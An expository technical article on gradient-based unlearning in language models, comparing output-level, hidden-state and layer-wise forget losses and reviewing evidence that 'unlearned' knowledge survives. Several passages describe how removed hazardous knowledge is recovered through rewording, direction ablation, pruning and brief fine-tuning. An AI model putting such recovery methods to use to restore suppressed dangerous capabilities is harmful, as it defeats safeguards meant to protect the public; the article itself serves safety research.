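# Layer-wise and token-restricted objectives in gradient-based unlearning for language models

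## How gradient-based unlearning works and what an objective must specify

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data, or a particular behaviour, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, the target may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, knowledge useful for building weapons, or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. The forget set is the text that represents the target, and the retain set is the text on which the model should behave as before.

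Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning of training data as reaching the same distribution of weights that retraining on only the retained data would give. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and a behaviour such as harmful compliance may come from records that nobody can identify. Gradient-based methods therefore approximate exact unlearning by expressing the desired change as a loss function and adjusting the weights through ordinary training until that loss is low. Researchers still disagree about how good the approximation is. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as being in its early stages, with basic problems of definition and evaluation still open, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most existing methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness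 to gain the others.

### From tokens to a loss

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a model common in unlearning experiments, has 32. At every token position, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, transforms the result with a small feed-forward network, and adds what it computed to the vector it received. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$, which depends only on the tokens up to and including position $t$.

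After the final layer the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This yields a score, or logit, $z_v$ for every candidate next token $v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss on token $t$ is

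$$c_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is zero when the model assigns the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

### The standard objective and gradient ascent

Most gradient-based methods minimise a sum of two terms, with a positive weight $\lambda$ setting the strength of the removal:

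$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Xu and colleagues' general form also allows a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The retain loss is usually either cross-entropy on the retain set or the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, one of the first papers on the subject, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) found that cross-entropy on ordinary text did not preserve ordinary behaviour well and that KL divergence worked best.

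Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. It negates the cross-entropy on the forget set, so minimising the objective makes the unwanted text less probable. The intuition is that gradient descent put the text into the model, so steps in the opposite direction should remove it.

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of the unwanted token's probability falls without bound as the probability goes to zero. The derivative of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p(y)$. Ordinary training settles because this derivative shrinks as $p(y)$ rises towards 1, but under ascent $p(y)$ falls towards 0, so the derivative grows towards 1 and stays there. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a linear softmax classifier, and proves for logistic regression that under certain conditions the weights drift away from their starting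 point in proportion to the number of steps.

A language model uses the same weights for all its text, so the drift also affects text outside the forget set. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using harmful question-and-answer pairs. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. The loss can be high while harmful replies continue because it measures only how improbable the listed answers have become, and a harmful question has many other harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, the harmful replies had stopped, but the model also produced nonsense in response to ordinary factual questions.

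Adding a retain loss helps only partly. With the KL term, the same model's rate of harmful replies fell from 47% to 1%, but the share of distinct tokens in its replies to those prompts fell from 0.787 to 0.118, and it had mostly stopped writing sentences. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) found the same tradeoff in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*. Among the baselines they compared, gradient ascent was usually the best at reducing harmful output and the worst at preserving normal answers. Training can be stopped early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

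Negative preference optimisation (NPO), their remedy, multiplies each example's ascent gradient by

$$\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of the unwanted answer under the current and the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant, so that the factor begins at 1 and fades towards zero as the answer becomes improbable. Representation-based losses act on hidden states instead of output probabilities: representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the usual example, pulls the hidden states of forget text at one layer towards a fixed random vector while holding those of retain text near their original values. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey, write RMU's forget loss as a squared distance, which cannot fall below zero.

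### Loss layers, updated layers and token positions

To say that a method "uses RMU at layer 7", or "applies gradient ascent to harmful answers", leaves much of the objective open. Suppose the prompt is "How do I break into a house?", the harmful answer is "You should cut the alarm wire", and the refusal is "You should not do that". The harmful answer belongs to the forget set and the refusal to the retain set. Treating each word as one token, a forget loss can take the general form

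$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S} \frac{\sum_t w_t\, d_t^{(l)}}{\sum_t w_t}$$

in which $d_t^{(l)}$ is whatever removal loss the method computes from the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$. The set $S$ contains the loss layers, and the token weights $w_t$ determine how much each position counts. A third setting does not appear in the formula at all, namely the layers whose weights training may change.

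An unlearning objective must specify the layers at which it computes its loss. When the model has processed "You should cut the alarm", its final hidden state at "alarm" determines the probability of "wire". Gradient ascent computes its loss from that final state alone. A loss at layer 7 of a 32-layer model uses the hidden state after seven layers and does not involve the 25 layers above. A layer-wise objective computes a loss at every layer and averages them. RepNoise, a 2024 method, combined such a loss with a token mask. A method can treat the refusal differently from the harmful answer, for example by disturbing the harmful answer at layer 7 and protecting the refusal through its output probabilities.

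The layers that training updates can differ from the layer where the loss is computed. Gradients travel backwards from the loss layer to the layers below it, so a loss at layer 7 on the harmful answer can change only the weights of layers 1 to 7. A loss at the output can change all 32 layers unless the experimenter freezes some. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes an implementation of RMU that tunes the target layer and the trainable layers independently. *REVS* (2024), a paper on deleting strings such as social security numbers, lists "layer ID 7" and "layers 5-6-7" for its RMU baseline, most naturally read as a loss at layer 7 and weight changes in layers 5 to 7. The refusal also passes through the updated layers, so any change made because of the harmful answer can alter the refusal too.

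There remain the token positions. Three ways of weighting the harmful answer look like this:

| Positions that count | You | should | cut | the | alarm | wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only tokens absent from the refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only tokens that carry the method of entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prompt has weight zero throughout. Yao and colleagues found a loss on the answer alone much more effective than one on the prompt and answer together. Under the first row, the forget loss makes "You should" less likely after this prompt, while the retain loss on the refusal makes it more likely. This is a gradient conflict, in which a small step down one loss raises the other. The third row keeps only the forget-specific tokens, which carry the targeted content, and leaves out structural tokens, which the model would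 produce without having seen the forget set. Ren and colleagues use the example of a sentence that gives 1988 as the birth year of an invented book's author. Making "The author of" or "was born in" improbable removes nothing about the author and harms the model's general use of language.

With cross-entropy, a loss weight on "wire" acts through the hidden state at "alarm", where the model predicts "wire". With a hidden-state loss, it acts on the vector at "wire", which can encode the whole sentence so far. The model's computations at a token can change even if the token's loss weight is zero, because the gradient from "wire" flows through attention into the computations at "You" and "should", and all positions share the same parameters.

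### What the benchmarks count as success

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled test built on 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. A model is fine-tuned on all of them and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors are invented, a reference model trained only on the remaining pairs has never seen the forgotten ones. For each question, the truth ratio divides the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers by that of a paraphrased right answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference. A good result has high model utility, which is a combined score on the material to be kept, and a forget quality above 0.05, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use to say that the test has not distinguished the two models.

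When Zhang and colleagues tried to unlearn 10% of TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss passed the threshold for forgetting while largely preserving utility. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, so the two goals do not always conflict. Above 2, forgetting got worse. They conjectured that the retain loss keeps sentence templates intact, so that the forget loss can act on the facts.

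*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers 4,157 expert-written, four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A good result is accuracy near the 25% expected from random guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Current methods fall short of this. In a comparison that Xu and colleagues cite, the best method, ReGLU, left a 7-billion-parameter model with an average accuracy of 35.1% on biology and computer security, while preserving at least 95% of its MMLU performance. WMDP only tests how well a model answers questions, so a low score does not show whether the model could assist in an actual attack.

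RWKU targets 200 famous real-world entities and tests recall with fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and nine types of adversarial prompt. A model that has unlearned a target well fails all of these tests on it but still answers questions about related subjects. BeaverTails is a dataset of question-and-answer pairs that human annotators marked as safe or unsafe, and it has no score of its own. Researchers train on the pairs or take test prompts from them, and report how often a model's replies are harmful. A lower rate is better, provided that the model's ordinary answers do not get worse.

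The choice of summary score can affect which method ranks highest. Xu and colleagues discuss a matched comparison on TOFU in which SimNPO, a relative of NPO, ranked above RMU on a combined measure of memorisation, privacy and utility, even though RMU suppressed memorised answers more strongly.

### Testing what remains inside the model

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. The logit lens is a way to check that takes little compute. It applies the final output matrix to an intermediate hidden state to get a next-token prediction. If the state at "alarm" after layer 20 already yields "wire" as a likely continuation, that state contains the content in a form the output matrix can use. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the content is absent, because the state may hold it in a form that the output matrix can use only after later layers convert it.

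Results in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) show this weakness. One model scored 44.3% on WMDP's computer-security questions before RMU and 28.6% afterwards. Its accuracy under the logit lens was also 28.6%. But accuracy rose to 39.8% under an attack that removes a direction from the hidden states, and to 40.6% under one that prunes parts of the network. The logit lens therefore did not reveal that most of the lost accuracy was recoverable.

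A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Researchers might train it to separate the house-breaking answer from the refusal at each layer, or to pick the right option of a WMDP question. Success shows that a linear classifier can make the distinction at that layer, but not that later layers use it. What success shows also depends on what the probe classifies. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU in which, after unlearning, the hidden states of forget questions formed a cluster far from those of both retained and never-seen questions. A probe for "belongs to the forget set" would do very well on such a model, which would show that the model still distinguishes the topic, but not that the answers survive. Failure rules out only a linear encoding that the probe could learn from its training examples. Li and colleagues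 cited the failure of linear probes as evidence that their own hidden-state method was robust. Surveys trace RMU to the same paper, and the recoveries just described suggest that failed probes alone are weak evidence of robustness.

In a relearning test, the experimenter briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast the removed behaviour or knowledge returns. Ren and colleagues report studies in which a small amount of training on related but harmless text, or on separate facts, was enough to bring it back. That text did not contain the answers, so unlearning had probably hidden them rather than removed them. This inference fails if the fine-tuning text contains the answers, because a model that never had them would also learn them. Xu and colleagues therefore call for a reference model given the same fine-tuning, and for controls that separate the effect of a shared topic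 from that of shared sentence structure. If a model does not relearn, the result covers only the dataset, learning rate and number of steps tested, and a longer or better-chosen run may still bring the behaviour or knowledge back.

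## Why a loss on the output alone may leave the behaviour in the model

The argument for computing a forget loss inside the network has three premises. First, training can satisfy a loss on the final output by changing mainly the late layers. Second, the hidden states of earlier layers then still contain the targeted content. Third, relearning takes little further training, because it only has to restore the late layers' use of that content. Layer-wise methods such as RepNoise follow this reasoning.

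How much the argument matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that suppress it, which only keep it out of the model's replies. They class gradient ascent as a removal method because of its aim, but discuss recent findings that it may in practice behave like suppression. Data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful answers. The distinction matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can inspect or fine-tune.

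### How late layers can satisfy an output loss

Take the house-breaking answer again, at the point where the model has read "alarm" and is about to predict "wire". Let $w_v$ be the row of the output matrix for token $v$, and suppose that the last layer adds a small extra vector $\delta$ to the final hidden state. Leaving aside the normalisation step before the output matrix, the log-probability of "wire" changes by about

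$$\delta \cdot \Big(w_{\text{wire}} - \sum_v p(v)\, w_v\Big)$$

The bracket is the row for "wire" minus the average of the rows, weighted by the model's current predictions. Any $\delta$ that points against it makes "wire" less likely. The last layer can produce such a $\delta$ by itself, leaving the hidden states of all lower layers unchanged. A loss on the output does not distinguish this solution from one in which the model no longer computes "wire" at all.

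Even at the output, training can reduce the loss in several ways. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can lower the target's probability by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Those other tokens may express the same content. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) compared replies after NPO with those of a retrained model and found that NPO suppressed exact matches but left replies considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained model's were. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU in which the original answer was "The author's full name is Hina Ameen." After NPO, the model opened its sentence differently but still gave the name, as "HinaAmeen". This does not always happen. For another invented author, the NPO model gave the same wrong name as a model that had never seen the forget set.

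That a late solution exists does not mean that training finds it. The gradient of an output loss reaches every layer. At a single token position, each layer adds its contribution to the vector it received, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(l)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(N)}}\,(I + J_N)(I + J_{N-1})\cdots(I + J_{l+1})$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_k$ holds the derivatives of layer $k$'s contribution with respect to its input. Multiplying out the brackets yields one term that is just the output gradient itself, which therefore arrives at every layer alongside the terms that later layers have transformed. Nothing in the mathematics confines the update to the top of the network, and only experiments can show where the change takes place.

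Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known one. A feed-forward network inside a layer works in two steps. It computes a list of coefficients from the incoming hidden state, and then adds up a set of stored value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Interpretability researchers often treat the value vectors as the place where facts are stored and the coefficients as the means of retrieving them. Hong and colleagues took ten well-known concepts for each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and unlearned them with two methods: gradient ascent with a KL retain term, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They then returned one kind of component to its original state, five neighbouring layers at a time, and computed

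$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance of the repaired model's logits from the original's}}{\text{distance of the unlearned model's logits from the original's}}$$

so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every depth, while restoring the coefficients of the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring the outputs of attention gave more than 0.3, but much of that was indirect, because restoring attention also changes the coefficients of later layers. When Hong and colleagues held the other components at their unlearned values, restoring attention gave only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients of the last three layers still gave about 0.8.

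The value-vector result is the firmer of these findings because it concerns weights, and undoing unlearning's changes to them made almost no difference. The coefficients are activations. A coefficient in the last layer depends on the hidden state entering that layer, and so on all the weights below it. Its change may therefore have begun much lower down, and restoring an activation so close to the output is bound to restore much of the output wherever the change began. Holding the other components fixed also favours late layers, since it blocks the indirect effects that restoring an early layer could have on the output. The experiment shows that the effect of unlearning passes through the late coefficients, but not that training changed mainly the late weights.

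Some measurements suggest that gradient ascent on the output loss may leave the behaviour in the model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used a gradient-based measure of how unlearning affects removal and retention, and found that gradient ascent had notably larger effects in shallow layers than in middle and deep ones. The paper interprets this as ascent distorting general knowledge held in the shallow layers, so these changes may be damage rather than removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examined the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B after one round of gradient ascent. The dominant direction of its hidden states was nearly unchanged at every layer, shifting slightly in the shallow and final layers.

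It is therefore doubtful that output-level unlearning changes mainly late layers. The argument only requires the weaker claim that the loss stops driving changes to the model once the output is right. This is clearly true of NPO, whose gradient fades regardless of what the earlier states still contain. Gradient ascent keeps changing the model, but often until it no longer produces usable text.

### Where in the network an answer forms

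Content can remain in earlier states after unlearning only if it was there before. Kim and colleagues used what they call a hijacking experiment to test whether it was. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and a second copy, the oracle, on everything except the 5% forget split, so the oracle never saw the authors to be forgotten. For every token in the forget answers, they gave the oracle the question and the correct preceding tokens. At one layer, they replaced the oracle's hidden state at the last position with the state that the model trained on all of TOFU had computed there. The oracle's remaining layers then finished the prediction.

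Without the replacement, the oracle predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, a high figure because many answer tokens are structural. With the replacement, accuracy rose to 100%. The 39% that the oracle predicted correctly only with the replacement are, in effect, the forget-specific tokens, and a single vector was enough to supply each of them.

The oracle had never seen the missing facts, so its later layers could not have supplied them. The transplanted state must already have determined the answer, and turning that state into a prediction must need only general abilities that both models share. Kim and colleagues call these two stages formation and readout. Using an oracle also rules out an explanation that earlier experiments of this kind, known as activation patching, usually left open. They usually put the transplanted state into a model that knew the fact or might have known it, so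 the receiving model could have completed the answer from a hint.

The layer at which the transplant works matters more than the 100%. After the last layer, only normalisation and the output matrix remain, and a transplant there would reproduce the trained model's prediction almost by construction. Kim and colleagues therefore define a boundary for each token, the earliest layer from which the transplant succeeds at that layer and at every later one:

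$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \text{the oracle predicts the right token from } h^{(k)} \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

The paper on the unlearning method TULIP reports that answers form at intermediate layers, and that the layer at which they form varies widely from token to token. TULIP therefore chooses a loss layer separately for each token.

The transplanted states came from a model that had not undergone unlearning. The experiment locates the answer in an intact network and makes it plausible that a change confined to later layers would leave the answer in place. It does not test whether real unlearning methods leave it there.

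### What earlier layers hold after deletion

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, gave early evidence that deletion can leave an answer in the model. Instead of gradient ascent, they used ROME, a model-editing method that computes a targeted change to particular weight matrices, to make the open model GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of a fact it knew. They then applied the logit lens to its intermediate layers and collected 20 candidate answers. The deleted answer was among them up to 38% of the time, and a single candidate was enough in 18% of cases. Often the answer rose into the most likely tokens in the middle layers and dropped out by the last layer.

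In these experiments, ROME edited the feed-forward weights of layer 6 using an objective applied to the output. The answer could still appear in intermediate states, so changing weights early in the network does not guarantee that the content is removed from the states of later layers.

Patil and colleagues also tried defences that resemble later layer-wise objectives. The most effective one trained the model to make its logit-lens predictions at a set of layers as even as possible across the vocabulary, averaging the loss over those layers. With ROME, it cut the success rate of the logit-lens attacks from 38% to 2.4%. A second defence pushed the answer out of the top candidates at each layer. It reduced the success rate to 4.4% for the attack it was designed against, which collects the top candidates, but only to 20% for an attack that looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between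 layers.

Neither defence stopped the simplest attack, rewording the question. Rewording recovered the answer in 29% of cases before the averaged defence and in 28% after it, again with 20 attempts. Training had made the answer hard to read from the layers for one wording, but the model could still produce it for another. So a low logit-lens score may be the direct result of training against the logit lens.

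Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, offer a more demanding test, and apply it to models that researchers had actually unlearned. They transplant hidden states into the fully trained model, which knows the forgotten facts, and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the fall when the state at layer $l$ comes from a model that never saw the forget set, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned model. The score for one question is

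$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

where the sum covers only the layers with $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ above 0.05, and clipping keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's states are as uninformative as those of a model that never saw the facts, the score is 1. If the full model can still decode the answer from them perfectly, it is 0. Lee and colleagues count only the tokens that name the fact.

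The transplant measure was tested on 30 models that had seen the forget set and 30 that had not. A perfect measure would correctly rank every pair of one model from each group, and random guessing would correctly rank half of them. The transplant measure ranked 97.1% correctly, against 92.7% for a version of the logit lens. The two measures can disagree, as they did on the answer "historical fiction". After the model was trained to prefer "I don't know", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, with complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13. The transplant measure gave 0.21, because the full model's later layers could still turn the hidden states from those layers into the answer.

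The results for eight methods on the 10% TOFU split, all with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, do not divide neatly between output losses and hidden-state losses:

| Method | What the forget loss does | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Trains on the model's own predictions, adjusted away from the forget set | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefers a plausible alternative answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Lowers the answer's probability, adjusted for length | 0.739 |
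| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Moves hidden states at one layer towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Lowers the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Trains the reply "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Six of the eight methods score below 0.77, the score that best separated the two groups of reference models, so by that threshold content does usually survive. But every method in the table except RMU computes its loss from the output, and most of them erase well over half of what the measure detects, so an output loss can evidently affect layers deep in the network. Each row also shows a single configuration, which Lee and colleagues selected by other criteria. When they included depth, NPO's chosen learning rate rose and its score increased by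 about 0.2. UNDIAL scored high but did poorly on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set, so depth alone does not make a method good.

Scores also vary with the kind of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while questions about names, book titles and other facts all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes", which changes how the model represents the answer. It has no such relation to a person's name.

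These results concern what another model can decode, which is different from what the unlearned model uses. In Lee and colleagues' test, the receiving model already encodes the facts, so it may complete an answer from a partial cue, such as a state that identifies the author but not the author's birthplace. Comparing against the model never trained on the forget set corrects for cues present in both models, but not for cues that remain only in the unlearned model. The remaining information may also have no effect on the unlearned model's replies. A company that offers a model only through a chat window could reasonably tolerate this, but it is a greater concern if someone can retrain the model to use that information.

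### Whether the residue explains relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues applied 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to Yi-6B on scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set then restored them to 80.0% and 65.0%.

The forget-set figure is weak evidence by itself, because the fine-tuning text contained the forgotten material. Some of the gain must come from new learning, since with NPO and a KL term the retrained model scored 83.8%, nearly five points above the original. The retain-set figure is stronger evidence, because accuracy there returned almost to its starting value even though the fine-tuning text did not contain the retain set. The model must have kept most of what it needed for that material while it was failing at it. However, it may have recovered a general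 ability to predict abstracts and code more than any particular knowledge.

Raising the learning rate sixfold during unlearning reduced both accuracies to about zero, and the same fine-tuning then restored them to only about 2%. Hidden states on forget text had moved more than ten times as far from their original positions as at the lower rate. Recovery thus depended on the condition of the network as well as on the fine-tuning text. But this network had lost its abilities generally, so we can infer little about selective removal from its failure to relearn.

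As a control, Lee and colleagues gave one pass over the TOFU forget set both to unlearned models and to a model that had never seen it. They measured how closely each model's answers then matched the reference wording, and compared the gain of the unlearned model, $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$, with that of the control, $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}$$

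An $R$ of 1 means equal gains. On the basic measure of wording, $R$ averaged 0.20, meaning the unlearned models gained far more. For a single model, an $R$ of 0.2 would mean a gain nine times as large. This is good evidence that models relearn what they once knew faster than other models learn it for the first time.

Recovery after fine-tuning does not show that decodable content in the hidden states is the cause. An unlearned model's weights are usually close to the original's, so a small update may be enough to undo the change wherever it lies. Fine-tuning can also restore a style of answering that unlearning disrupted. Lee and colleagues report that their depth score behaves much more similarly in the two kinds of model during relearning, with $R = 0.90$, and infer that fine-tuning repairs the output without greatly altering deeper knowledge. But they tested each measure only on models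 that the measure itself had classed as unlearned. The models behind the 0.90 had passed the depth threshold, while those behind the 0.20 had passed only a test of wording, so the two figures come from differently selected groups of models and are not a before-and-after comparison of one group.

Recovery without training avoids most of these difficulties, since the model cannot learn the answer from a prompt that omits it. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that emphasising keywords could bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge. They say existing methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable in this way or to damage general performance. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that such approaches to recovery fail once a model has collapsed, even where fine-tuning still recovers the knowledge, so a failed prompt does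 not show that the knowledge is gone.

The type of fine-tuning text matters as well. In Xu, Yue and colleagues' main experiments, fine-tuning on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance, while retain text and unrelated text restored it more slowly. They found one case where unlearning looked durable, using WAGLE, a method that restricts gradient ascent and its retain loss to selected influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retain text raised it only to 46.9%. In a similar run, unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. But retain accuracy had dropped by 10 to 14 points, and neither test used the forget set, the most effective text for relearning.

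### From residual content to a loss inside the network

Even if residual content drives relearning, a loss on hidden states helps only if it removes that content. RMU uses such a loss, yet its depth score was lower than those of four output-level methods. WMDP accuracy also recovered after RMU under attacks that involved no fine-tuning, which suggests that RMU left some of the content in place. Moving a state to a place where later layers no longer decode it can satisfy a hidden-state loss, much as a late correction can satisfy an output loss. Ren and colleagues therefore class redirecting hidden states as suppression.

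Intervening in earlier layers is not always better, either. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a hidden-state term to SimNPO on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Extending the term from the last layer to the last four lowered the forgetting score from 0.97 to 0.87 and utility from 0.70 to 0.68. The paper's explanation is that invented biographies are high-level content, which sits mainly in late layers, while early layers hold knowledge that the forget and retain sets share. WAGLE obtained its apparently durable result with an output loss by restricting which weights could change.

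## Applying the loss at one layer, at several or at every layer

Methods that compute the forget loss inside the network differ widely in which layers they use. RMU uses one layer for all text, while TULIP picks a layer for each token of the answer. A 2026 method for reducing toxic language uses nine layers, and RepNoise uses every layer.

### The layer-wise loss and the weights it reaches

The layer-wise objective turns the logit lens into a training loss. Let $W$ be the output matrix and $\phi$ the normalisation step before it. Applying both to the hidden state at layer $l$ gives that layer's own prediction of the next token, and the cross-entropy on answer token $y_t$ is

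$$c_t^{(l)} = -\log\Big[\text{softmax}\big(W\phi(h_{t-1}^{(l)})\big)\Big]_{y_t}$$

The state comes from position $t-1$ because that is where the model predicts token $t$. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a model of $N$ layers, gradient ascent at every layer minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^{(l)}$$

Keeping only the term for $l = N$, at full weight, gives ordinary gradient ascent.

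The hidden state $h^{(l)}$ depends only on the weights of layers 1 to $l$. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of layer $k$ and $\ell^{(l)}$ for the loss at layer $l$, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=k}^{N}\frac{\partial \ell^{(l)}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

This sum has $N-k+1$ terms. In a model with four layers, the number of loss terms that reach each layer's weights is:

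| Loss layers | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 only (the output) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every layer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a 32-layer model, a loss at every layer sends 32 terms to the first layer and one to the last.

Averaging gives each term a weight of $1/N$. In the four-layer model, the terms that reach layer 1 have a combined weight of 1, while the single term that reaches layer 4 has a weight of 1/4. A retain loss at the output reaches both layers at full weight. If the terms are similar in size and point the same way, the objective favours removal in the first layer and preservation in the last. Changing the layer weights can reduce this imbalance but cannot reverse it, since every term that reaches a later layer also reaches all the earlier ones. The actual updates may look quite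 different, because terms can cancel and gradients can grow or shrink as they propagate back through the layers.

The layer-wise loss makes it harder for training to succeed by a late correction, in which the last layer alone makes "wire" improbable. In an invented example, the cross-entropy on "wire" is 9, 6, 1 and 0.5 at the four layers, so layer 3 already gives "wire" a probability of 0.37. If the last layer raises its own loss from 0.5 to 10, the average climbs from 4.1 to 6.5, but the term at layer 3 is unchanged and its gradient still acts on layers 1 to 3. The average is also a poor measure of success, because one very large term can hide a small one.

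In the same example, gradient ascent has the weakness of pushing hardest at the layers where the logit lens gives "wire" the lowest probability. The gradient on the word's logit has size $1-p$, which is about 1.0 at layer 1 and 0.39 at layer 4.

Other losses stop once a layer no longer yields the answer. The second of Patil and colleagues' defences, which pushes the answer out of each layer's top candidates, minimises

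$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\max\big(0,\; p^{(l)}(y) - p^{(l)}_{k} + m\big)$$

where $p^{(l)}(y)$ is the answer's probability at layer $l$, $p^{(l)}_k$ is that of the $k$-th most likely token and $m$ is a margin. The term for a layer is zero once the answer is at least $m$ less likely than the $k$-th candidate. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) later included this defence, along with the one that evens out each layer's predictions, in tests on models that also process images.

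Applying a loss at several layers does not guarantee removal at those layers. When Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the top-candidates attack succeeded 22.2% of the time against a loss that only lowered the answer's output probability, and 1.7% of the time against the defence that evens out predictions. The same defence helped much less with MEMIT, a related editing method that changes three layers instead of one, where it reduced the attack's success only from 39.2% to 34.2%. They suggest that MEMIT may have made weaker edits.

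Every term in the loss also uses the output matrix. Unless the experimenter freezes it, training can raise the loss at all layers by changing the row for "wire" without changing the hidden states. An attacker who restored the old row could then recover the word from the hidden states.

Early-exit models, which can stop before their last layer to save time, suggest another drawback of applying the loss at every layer. They are trained on the same sum with the opposite sign, so that every layer learns to predict the next token. *LayerSkip* (2024) reports that including all layers at every training step slowed training and lowered the accuracy of the last layer. It therefore applied the loss at only some layers at a time, either in rotation or by adding layers gradually from the last to the first. *BitSkip* (2025) applies the loss at every layer but gives the earliest layers the most weight,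 in proportion to $1/(l+1)$ with layers numbered from zero. In unlearning, such a weighting would strengthen the tilt towards the first layers.

### What the output matrix can read in early layers

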